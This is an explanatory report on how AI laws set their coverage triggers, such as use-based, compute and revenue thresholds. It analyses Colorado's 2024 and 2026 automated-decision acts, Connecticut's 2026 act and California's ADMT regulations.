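# What AI laws cover and what they miss: how statutory triggers define regulated systems

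## What is a statutory trigger, and when does it catch too much or too little?

A statutory trigger is the test in a law that determines whether the law's duties apply to a system, a decision or a company. Most areas of regulation have them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives two American examples: a business with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below a threshold for record-keeping duties in labour law, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

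Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) need triggers because the term covers so much: spam filters, translation tools, programs that rank job applicants, models that write software. Legislators rarely want to impose the same duties on all of these. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, therefore singles out some systems by their use and some models by the amount of computation used to train them. Several US states have passed laws with tests based on decisions about people's jobs or housing, on computation, or on a company's revenue. Each law's duties apply only to companies that meet its trigger, so a law can miss a dangerous product and cover a harmless one.

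These laws repeatedly refer to a *developer*, who builds the system, and a *deployer*, who uses it on or for other people. If a software firm sells a résumé-ranking program to a hospital, which uses it to rank applicants for nursing jobs, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

Triggers for large models often use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step by a computer. FLOP measures a total, like miles driven, whereas engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI work that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, it would take about a thousand such chips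 a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU AI Act, and about ten thousand to reach 10^26 in the same time, the figure in California and New York law. Training compute excludes the operations a finished model performs when people use it, which engineers call inference, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing compute threshold that attaches a duty to them.

### Why lawmakers use proxies

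The simplest trigger would be the word "AI" itself. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) checked existing definitions against six requirements drawn from EU and US legal principles and good drafting practice. A legal definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The only requirement the existing definitions clearly met was flexibility. For example, a definition based on the ability to achieve goals covers game-playing programs that need no regulation. It also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though regulators should worry about that car most. Schuett recommended that lawmakers start from the risks they want to reduce and then name the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause them.

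A law that imposed duties on any system above a certain level of risk would be hard to apply. Risk usually means the likelihood of an event together with the severity of the harm, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, and nobody can measure the likelihood with any confidence for the most capable models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the estimation as extremely hard, especially for rare events with very large effects. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates if those estimates freed them from duties. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, which is too late for a duty that was supposed to apply during training.

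So lawmakers use a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for risk. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a proxy partly by how early it can be determined, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Training compute is available early because developers estimate it before training to plan their budgets. The number of users may be a better indicator of how far a harm would spread, but it can't be counted until after release. Companies also find simple proxies more predictable, which according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) helps explain why thresholds based on computing power, revenue and spending are so common.

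A proxy still does not establish whether a system is dangerous. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that lawmakers may have good practical reasons to limit the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models to those above a threshold, but that a model below it can still produce systemic risk.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, described rules as entrenched generalisations. A rule replaces its justification with something easier to observe. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is meant to make people drive safely, but it restricts only their speed. That generalisation holds often enough to be useful, but it fails in particular cases. *Over-inclusion* happens when a trigger covers cases that do not pose the harm the law is aimed at, such as an alert driver who breaks the limit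 by doing 60 on an empty, dry road and endangers nobody. *Under-inclusion* happens when it leaves out cases that do pose the harm, such as an exhausted driver who obeys the limit by doing 50 in thick fog but may kill someone.

Schauer called a rule "entrenched" when it gives officials a reason to follow it even where doing so fails to serve the rule's purpose. A police officer enforcing a 55-mile-per-hour limit decides only how fast the car was going, not what speed is too fast or which drivers are good enough to ignore the sign. If she were told to "ensure safe driving" instead, she would have to judge each case against that purpose. Lawyers call this kind of instruction a *standard*. AI laws contain both rules and standards. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, while a clause covering software that is a "substantial factor" in a decision works more like a standard, at least until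 a regulator or court settles what "substantial" means.

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of cost. Rules typically cost more to create because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more later because people trying to comply and judges hearing cases must work out what the standard requires. Kaplow added that conduct is more likely to match the law when people can find out at low cost how it applies to them. He treated how detailed a law should be as a separate question. A list of regulated uses can run to several pages and still be a rule, just as a compute threshold with a single number is.

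Officials can also correct an overbroad trigger more easily than one that is too narrow. Schauer imagined a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, which seems modest. Using the rule to turn away a bear extends it beyond its wording, which looks like a larger assertion of authority. Schauer cautioned that this contrast depends on a particular view of official power, but it applies fairly well to AI laws. A regulator who declines to pursue a harmless system will hear few complaints, while one who pursues a system outside the statute's wording can expect to lose in court. Drafters therefore have some reason to worry more about gaps than about excess when the regulator can grant exemptions.

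Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that compute thresholds can catch too much or too little. A threshold can miss a misinformation bot, which needs little computation, and include a climate model, which needs a lot but poses no threat. The climate example is weaker against the EU, California and New York thresholds, which apply only to general-purpose models. The paper makes a stronger point about evasion. After EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops may carry comparable or greater risks.

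A trigger based on what a system does would be harder to design around. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), such functional tests fit the risk more closely than mechanical thresholds, but they depend on self-reports that regulators cannot easily verify, whereas regulators can check whether a system meets a mechanical threshold.

### The families of trigger

The triggers in AI laws and proposals fall into five families, and a single law often combines several.

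| Family | What the test looks at | What lawmakers wrote it for | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or decision | Whether someone uses the system for hiring, lending, housing and the like | Unfair or unexplained decisions about individuals | When a deployer chooses the use |
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | Large-scale harm from very capable general models | Before training, as an estimate |
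| Company size | Revenue or number of staff | Sparing small firms costs they cannot bear | At any time, from company records |
| Capability or official designation | Test results, or a regulator's decision to name a model | Particular dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws to attack | After training and testing |
| Actual harm | An accident or other incident | Harms that nobody listed in advance | After the event |

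Some triggers depend on use and others on compute because the technologies differ. Wang and colleagues point out that systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants, all serve as tools for decisions, so they raise similar worries about fairness and explanation. A law can address those worries by naming the decisions. A general-purpose model has no such shared purpose, since the same model may write children's stories and debug software. The model's size and the computation behind it are technical features common to all its uses, and a lawmaker who wants to regulate the model before anyone has put it to a particular use has little else on which to base a trigger.

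Laws often combine families of triggers because each family leaves something out. California and New York law define a *frontier model* as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a *large frontier developer* as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The regulator can also consider other evidence, including capability tests and numbers of users, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models that the numerical thresholds miss.

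Whether a trigger covers too much or too little depends on what the law is for. Schuett accordingly defines over-inclusive wording as wording that covers cases that need no regulation "according to the regulation's objective". A law against unfair hiring covers too little if it misses a popular screening program that turns applicants away because of their race, but not if it misses a model that could help someone make a bioweapon. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise lawmakers to choose a threshold that matches the intent. If the aim is to protect start-ups, revenue or head count may serve. If the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, test results for that capability are more relevant.

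### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a legislature is considering whether to widen a trigger so that it covers one more group of systems. For a typical system in that group, over one year, let *p* be the chance that it causes serious harm, *r* the share of that harm the duty would prevent, *H* the size of the harm in money, and *c* the cost of complying. Covering the group is worthwhile if

**p × r × H > c**

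The left side is the harm we can expect the law to prevent, and the right side is the burden of preventing it. All figures in the table below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| System and duty | p | r | H | p × r × H | c | Worth covering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener, yearly bias audit | 1 in 10 | 40% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Tool that sorts résumés by date, same audit | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | $500,000 | $200 | $15,000 | No |
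| Frontier model, published safety plan and incident reports | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $100 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Frontier model, licence and long delay before release | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | $100 billion | $3 million | $50 million | No |

An audit of the résumé screener is narrowly worthwhile because it costs $15,000 and prevents $20,000 of expected harm, mostly wages that rejected applicants would have earned. The sorting tool handles the same résumés for the same employers but hardly ever harms anyone, so a trigger broad enough to include it wastes nearly all the money spent auditing it.

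In the frontier-model example, 9,999 of every 10,000 models would cause no catastrophe in a given year, so nearly all of them are false positives in the everyday sense. The light duty is still worth having. A duty pays for itself if *p* is at least *c* / (*r* × *H*). That minimum is 7.5% for the résumé audit, or roughly one harmful screener in thirteen, and one model in 20,000 for the light frontier duty. Catastrophic harm can therefore justify a trigger that covers a great many harmless systems, provided the duty is cheap. The licensing scheme in the last row prevents three times as much harm as the light duty but costs a hundred times as much, so it fails the test by a wide margin.

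The formula is weak because nobody can currently estimate *p* to within a factor of ten. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the light duty prevents only $100,000 of expected harm and no longer covers its cost. The formula therefore cannot settle the argument over frontier models, but it shows where people disagree. People who differ about broad triggers may agree on the cost of a safety report and the scale of a pandemic, and disagree only about how likely a model is to help cause one.

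Wang and colleagues are generally sceptical of technical triggers but accept them on three conditions: regulation by use or consequence is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harms. They count catastrophic risk among the better candidates for such triggers because compensation or punishment after the event may come too late to help.

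A common reply is that false positives do harm beyond the compliance costs, because regulators have limited staff. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about systems for reporting accidents, note that overly broad criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". In the formula, this lowers *r* for every covered system, including the dangerous ones. If filings from harmless models cut *r* for the light frontier duty from 10% to 4%, the expected benefit would drop to $400,000 a model. The duty would then cost more than the harm it prevented, even for the models that should be covered.

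Broad triggers can also favour large firms. A $500,000 compliance cost is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but it would take a tenth of a start-up's $5 million budget. Heim and Koessler expect that as chips and training methods improve, developers with fewer resources will exceed a fixed compute threshold, making the requirements more burdensome and oversight more expensive.

They propose using compute only as an initial filter. Developers whose models cross the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help decide whether more expensive safeguards apply. The developer of a harmless model would then face only some paperwork and a round of testing. This largely answers the objection about small firms, but it does less to save regulators' time, since someone still has to read the notifications. It also addresses only the error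 of catching too much, because a dangerous model below the threshold would never reach the evaluation that would have shown the danger.

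## How did Colorado define a "consequential decision", and why did it rewrite its law?

Colorado has twice enacted an AI law triggered by decisions about individuals. Governor Jared Polis signed the first, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, describes it as the nation's first comprehensive state AI law. It never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which will apply to decisions that companies make on or after 1 January 2027.

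Both acts cover a tool if it plays a large enough part in a *consequential decision*, which is a decision that seriously affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or health care. The *influence test* is the clause that sets how large that part must be. Legislators kept this structure but rewrote the definition of a consequential decision, the influence test and the exclusions.

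### Clause by clause

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a decision as consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident got something in one of eight areas, or on what it cost: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The legislature's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops legal services and keeps the other seven, somewhat narrowed. Employment now means work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which seems to leave out a delivery company's decision to remove a driver who works as an independent contractor. A higher price counts only if it is likely to limit or fundamentally alter someone's access. But the new act also protects some people who live elsewhere, as long as a company doing business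 in Colorado is assessing them for an opportunity there.

The rewrite also changed which technology the law covers. The 2024 act applied to AI systems, which it defined as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The 2026 act applies to *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), which "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The computation clause is broader than the old definition because a program that adds up points under fixed rules uses computation but arguably doesn't infer anything. The personal-data condition narrows the new definition only slightly, since a tool that scores a job applicant will nearly always process information about her.

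The new text is clearly narrower in its influence test. Under the 2024 act, a system was "high-risk" if it "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, even if it did not do so in the case at hand. A recruiter who looked at a score and then ignored it was arguably still using a high-risk system, because the score could have changed her mind.

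To be covered by the 2026 act, an ADMT must "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trifling one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Some companies still find this too broad. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told the attorney general that the threshold was significantly lower than California's, which requires a tool to replace or substantially replace human decision-making.

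Both acts list technologies that they exclude, but the lists work differently. Colorado's 2024 act excluded calculators, databases, spell-checkers, spreadsheets, AI-enabled video games, anti-fraud tools without facial recognition and chatbots that answer questions under a policy against harmful content, among others. Each lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The exclusion for spreadsheets, for example, therefore applied only to those the act would not have covered anyway. Two other exclusions did not have that condition, one for systems intended for a narrow procedural task and one for systems that look for patterns in past decisions without replacing a human assessment.

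The 2026 act's exclusions apply before its influence test. Databases, calculators and certain spreadsheets are not ADMT, and neither is a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A general chatbot is excluded if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The act also excludes categories of activity, including advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. A bank customer who loses her account because a fraud model flagged it may therefore get no explanation under this law, though losing the account could harm her as much as being refused a loan.

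### The attorney general's two tests

The act permits but does not require the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to clarify "materially influence" by rule. The rules he must adopt by 1 January 2027 concern disclosures and consumers' rights. He chose to address the influence test as well, and in August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two versions for comment.

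Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it has "only a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and an output may qualify as de minimis when independent factors "played a significantly larger role". Standard 2 therefore brings back the 2024 phrase "substantial factor" with a much stricter meaning. A recruiter might see a software score, read the applicant's whole file, hold a long interview and then reject him mainly because of the interview. The score would probably count under Standard 1, because its impact was more than trivial, but it might not count under Standard 2.

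Both versions presume that an output materially influenced the decision if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or it filtered what that person saw, and the outcome is consistent with it. The deployer can offer evidence to the contrary. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, concluded that the description fits most résumé-ranking software, and that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

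The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft dated 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Under the draft, consistently applied hard cut-offs also count as evidence against the presumption. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, had asked for this because many lenders automatically refuse applicants for reasons such as a recent bankruptcy, and use software only to apply that rule faster.

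Crenshaw still objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", and the objection has some merit. Suppose that a tool and a reviewer each reach the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the reviewer opens the tool's output but gives it no weight. They will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the presumption will apply to all of them. The argument for the presumption is that only the deployer knows how its reviewer worked, so a rejected applicant cannot show that a score swayed the reviewer. The Chamber instead wants independent review to be part of the definition, which would probably require the attorney general to prove that a review was not independent.

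The department held its public hearing on 26 October, with final rules still to come. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the hearing complained about the short time left to comply. The act's effective-date clause does not make the start date depend on the attorney general finishing the rules, although Davis Polk, a law firm, treats it that way. Companies could therefore have to apply the influence test as the statute words it, with little time to study the final rules.

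### Four systems under both acts

The table applies the two statutes to four tools. The last column gives the points that the attorney general's rules could settle.

| System | 2024 act | 2026 act | What the rules could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranker | Inside | Inside in most uses | Whether a recruiter's own full review takes a decision outside |
| Tenant-screening score | Inside | Inside in most uses | The same, and the effect of a landlord's fixed cut-offs |
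| Chatbot that drafts a loan officer's memo | Probably inside | Outside if it only drafts or summarises, inside if it also scores or recommends | What "solely" drafting includes |
| Ordinary spreadsheet | Outside | Outside if it requires human analysis, possibly inside if its formulas settle the result | Whether fixed if-then rules count as covered ADMT |

Whether the act covers a decision made with the *résumé ranker* can vary between applicants for the same job. Suppose the software ranks 200 applicants for a nursing post and a recruiter reads only the top 40 résumés. The other 160 lost their chance because of the ranking, and the employer could hardly rebut the presumption, since nobody considered anything else about them. For the top 40, a recruiter with the authority and knowledge to judge them independently might take the decision outside the act under Standard 2. This line is reasonable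 if the worry is decisions that no human really made, but it means an employer may not know whether it owes an applicant an explanation until it has checked how its recruiter handled that application.

Both acts cover the *tenant-screening score* because both apply to housing and to scores. In one example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a tenant pays a deposit of two months' rent instead of one after the software gave him a property-damage risk score of 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to tell him the score and the data behind it. Many landlords buy such scores from a vendor and never run the software themselves, which the department admitted the act "does not explicitly contemplate". The draft rules define "deploy" as using the technology in a way that materially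 influences a decision, which would include those landlords. A landlord could still rebut the presumption by showing that the applicant failed a fixed requirement, such as an income of three times the rent, regardless of the score.

The *chatbot* is the clearest change. In 2024 a substantial factor included any AI-generated content about a consumer that a company used as a basis for its decision, which would cover a memo about a borrower. Summing up someone's finances for a lending decision is more than a narrow procedural task, though the bank might have argued otherwise. The 2026 act exempts drafting and summarising. The exemption does not apply if the memo ends with "recommend decline" or sorts the borrower into a risk class, because the tool is then no longer used solely for drafting. But a summary can sway a loan officer without recommending anything, for example by leaving out the borrower's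 recent pay rise, and that memo would be outside the act even if it determined the outcome.

The *spreadsheet* was outside the 2024 act unless it contained AI that was a substantial factor in the decision. The 2026 act excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models, so a housing manager's table of applicants is still outside. If she adds formulas that total each applicant's points and mark everyone below 60 as rejected, it is hard to say that the sheet requires human analysis, and it does compute an output about individuals. It could then count as covered ADMT. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that threshold checks and if-then rules fall outside the definition, since such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". That would exempt a lot of harmless software, along with any fixed rule that shuts out a protected group.

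### Why lawmakers rewrote the act

When Polis signed the 2024 act, he objected in a letter that it would create a complex compliance regime for developers and deployers, and that it regulated the results of using an AI system whether or not anyone had intended to discriminate. That June he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to confine the law to the highest-risk systems and to move the burden away from small companies that only use other firms' software. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. The replacement grew out of a March draft bill by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), whose title the legislature adopted.

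xAI, which develops the Grok models, added pressure by suing over the 2024 act in April 2026. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case might delay the replacement too. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was on hold. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a column for an association of privacy professionals, still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance deadline.

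Much of the business criticism was about the original act's duties more than its scope. The law firm Lathrop GPM says it targeted the broad risk-management obligations and impact assessments. The new act removes both, along with the duty to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In their place, a deployer must tell people that it uses a covered ADMT and, within thirty days of an adverse outcome, explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers documentation about the tool's uses, training data and limits.

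Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, notes that the act "retains broad applicability" despite the lighter duties. In terms of the previous section's cost formula, legislators cut *c*, the cost of complying, far more than the number of systems covered, which makes a broad trigger easier to defend. They probably cut *r* as well, because a notice after a rejection prevents less discrimination than a check before anyone uses the tool. Nobody can say how much less, because the 2024 act never took effect. The complaints that it covered too much were therefore predictions, with no results to test them against.

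Enforcement will be limited. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

### Who drops out and who comes in

Some of the most likely users of these tools are now exempt. Health care and insurance are two of the seven areas, but most of the act does not apply to organisations under the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, such as hospitals and health insurers, or to firms working for them. Health-care providers qualify for this exemption only if they operate from a location in Colorado. Insurers already covered by Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as compliant. Medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. Holland & Knight (2026) describe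 these protections as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act.

Despite the exemptions, hospitals and insurers remain covered as employers, so the hospital that ranks nursing applicants still owes them notices. A hospital that uses ADMT to decide who gets financial help with a bill must explain the tool's role. The act still covers lenders and schools, but they can meet its notice duties through notices they already give under federal law. For lenders, this works only if those notices contain what Colorado requires.

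Consumer groups see the rules as another way for companies to avoid the act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, welcomed the rulemaking in July, but in October it told the department that much of the draft would let deployers go on escaping responsibility for the harm they cause. The worry is fair because, under Standard 2, a company can leave the act's scope by giving a trained employee the authority to decide and showing that she looked at other substantial information. If she really did, the applicant got much of what the law is meant to secure, but the company's own records may be the only evidence if she instead spent thirty seconds on each file.

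The 2026 act is wider than the 2024 act in one respect, because it has no exemption for small deployers. The 2024 act excused deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees from the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and a public statement about their systems, if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the new act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. A landlord with three staff therefore has the same duties as a national chain. The practical change is limited, because small deployers already owed consumers notices and explanations under the 2024 act, and the new act abolishes for everyone the main duties they were exempt from. Keeping records for three years is probably the main addition.

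### Models that decide nothing about anyone

Neither act covers general-purpose models as such. For example, a model might be able to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. However dangerous that ability is, it could not make the model high-risk under the 2024 act and cannot make it a covered ADMT now, because an attack on the grid is not a decision about anyone's job, lease or loan. Neither definition depends on the amount of computation behind the model, the size of its developer or the results of its safety tests. Colorado was aiming at unfair treatment of individuals, so omitting these factors does not make the law under-inclusive for its own purpose.

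The model could still come under the 2026 act through someone else's product. If a software firm built a résumé ranker on top of it, the ranker would be a covered ADMT, and the firm would have to give documentation to the employers who bought it. The model's developer would have to provide documentation only if it had marketed, configured or licensed the model for that kind of use, and even then the documents would be about hiring.

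## How do Connecticut and California draw the line around automated decisions?

Connecticut and California both started from proposals about as broad as Colorado's 2024 act and ended with narrower rules. Connecticut legislators cut the list of covered decisions to employment alone, so the state's new rules on automated decisions don't protect a tenant who is refused a flat because of a screening score, however much the score mattered. California's privacy agency kept five areas but tightened its influence test, so its rules cover a tool only when it replaces human judgement. The privacy rules therefore don't protect a California tenant in the same position if someone at the letting company properly reviewed the score first.

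### Connecticut's route from nine sectors to one

*Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) lists nine sectors in which Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024 would have applied: criminal assessment, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An early version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), covered only systems built or modified to make a decision in these sectors or to be "a controlling factor" in one. By late April, legislators had loosened this to a "substantial factor", which meant that the output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Colorado enacted nearly the same definition in May. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, complete yearly impact assessments and, after a refusal, provide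 an explanation and a chance to appeal.

The Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 on party lines, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) by CBIA, the state's main business association. The House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont had said he would veto it. Fortune (2024) reported that Lamont worried that burdensome rules would send AI start-ups to Georgia or Texas.

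The bill came back in 2025 with a stricter test for how much an output had to influence a decision. The April text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted an output as a substantial factor only if it "alters the outcome of a consequential decision". MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* contrasted this with Colorado's "assists in making" wording. The April text also excluded outputs if a person had meaningfully considered the data behind them and had the authority to change the result.

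In May the Senate removed most of the duties. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025) lists reasonable care and the provisions on general-purpose AI among the deletions. Companies would still have had to give notice, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal. The Senate also removed health care and insurance from the list of decisions, but it returned the influence test to the looser 2024 wording, without the exclusion for human involvement. Senators apparently accepted a broad test once it carried lighter duties. The Senate passed the amended bill 32 to 4 (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). Lamont threatened another veto, and the House again did not take up the bill (CT Mirror, 2025).

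The third attempt succeeded when Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). The 74-page act, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also regulates companion chatbots, AI subscriptions and the labelling of synthetic media. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment. They apply to technology that processes personal data and computes an output that is "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence" a decision about someone's employment. A substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome".

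This wording combines two phrases that other laws use separately. An output has to be a substantial factor in either case, so "materially influence" probably widens the test very little. CBIA's *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* still called the definition "intentionally broad", and for employers it is fairly broad. It covers hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, selection for training and the terms of employment, with no exemption for small firms.

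The act excludes from employment-related decisions any decision "made with respect to" health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a packer because tracking software flagged her as slow. The act lists dismissal among the decisions it covers, but the employer could argue that it made this dismissal with respect to productivity monitoring and therefore owes her no notice. If courts accept that argument, the act will not cover one of the most common ways people lose their jobs because of software.

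The duties begin on 1 October 2027. Before the decision, an employer must give the applicant or employee a written notice that names the tool, its purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data came from. If the tool interacts with people directly, the employer must tell them so unless it is obvious. Only developers that marketed, configured or sold the tool for employment decisions must supply the information employers need for these notices. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the act requires no risk assessments. It also leaves out the explanation and the appeal that the Senate had kept in 2025. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he may give employers sixty days to correct violations that occur in the first three months.

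Another provision took effect a year earlier, on 1 October 2026. It bars an employer accused of discrimination from using its reliance on an automated tool as a defense, although a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias.

### Connecticut's other trigger: frontier developers

Section 2 of the same act has a separate trigger that does not depend on decisions about individuals. It applies to a "frontier developer", which is anyone doing business in Connecticut who trains, starts training or intends to train a foundation model above the 10^26-operation threshold that California and New York also use. The count includes computation for later fine-tuning. The revenue threshold for a *large* frontier developer is also the same as in those states: $500 million a year, including affiliates' revenue. Connecticut attaches only whistleblower duties to these thresholds.

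Since 1 October 2026, no frontier developer may have a policy or contract that allows it to punish employees for whistleblowing that state law already protects. It also may not retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage certain severe risks if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of this kind, and it must inform these employees of their rights. The risks include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful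 human oversight.

By 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously. It must update them on its investigation and share the reports with its directors and officers at least every quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

These duties impose little burden, so it matters little that the trigger may also cover developers of harmless models. But the section does not require safety tests, a published safety plan or incident reports to the state. The anonymous reports go to the company, and the maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a firm with $500 million in revenue. The attorney general's power to seek an injunction is probably the greater threat. The act will help with a dangerous model only if an employee notices the danger and someone acts on the warning.

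The act's two triggers can apply to the same company for unrelated reasons. An AI laboratory that uses ranking software to hire engineers will have to give applicants notices because it is an employer, and it must protect its safety staff because it is a frontier developer. A small recruitment firm that scores applicants with a simple formula will only have to give the notices.

### California's privacy regulations

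The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, its rules on automated decisionmaking technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

California's rules apply when a business uses ADMT to make a *significant decision*, the state's term for a consequential decision. These decisions concern financial or lending services, housing, education, health care, and employment or independent contracting. The inclusion of independent contracting covers freelance drivers, whom Colorado's new act seems to leave out. The business must also be covered by the CCPA, either because it is large enough or because it handles enough personal data. The California Privacy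 Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts 24,667 firms that meet the $28 million revenue criterion and another 27,659 that qualify in other ways.

Under California's influence test, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) is technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A tool substantially replaces a person when the business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

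A business that meets the trigger must give notice before it uses the tool, explain on request how the tool reached its output, and in many cases let people opt out. It must also carry out a risk assessment.

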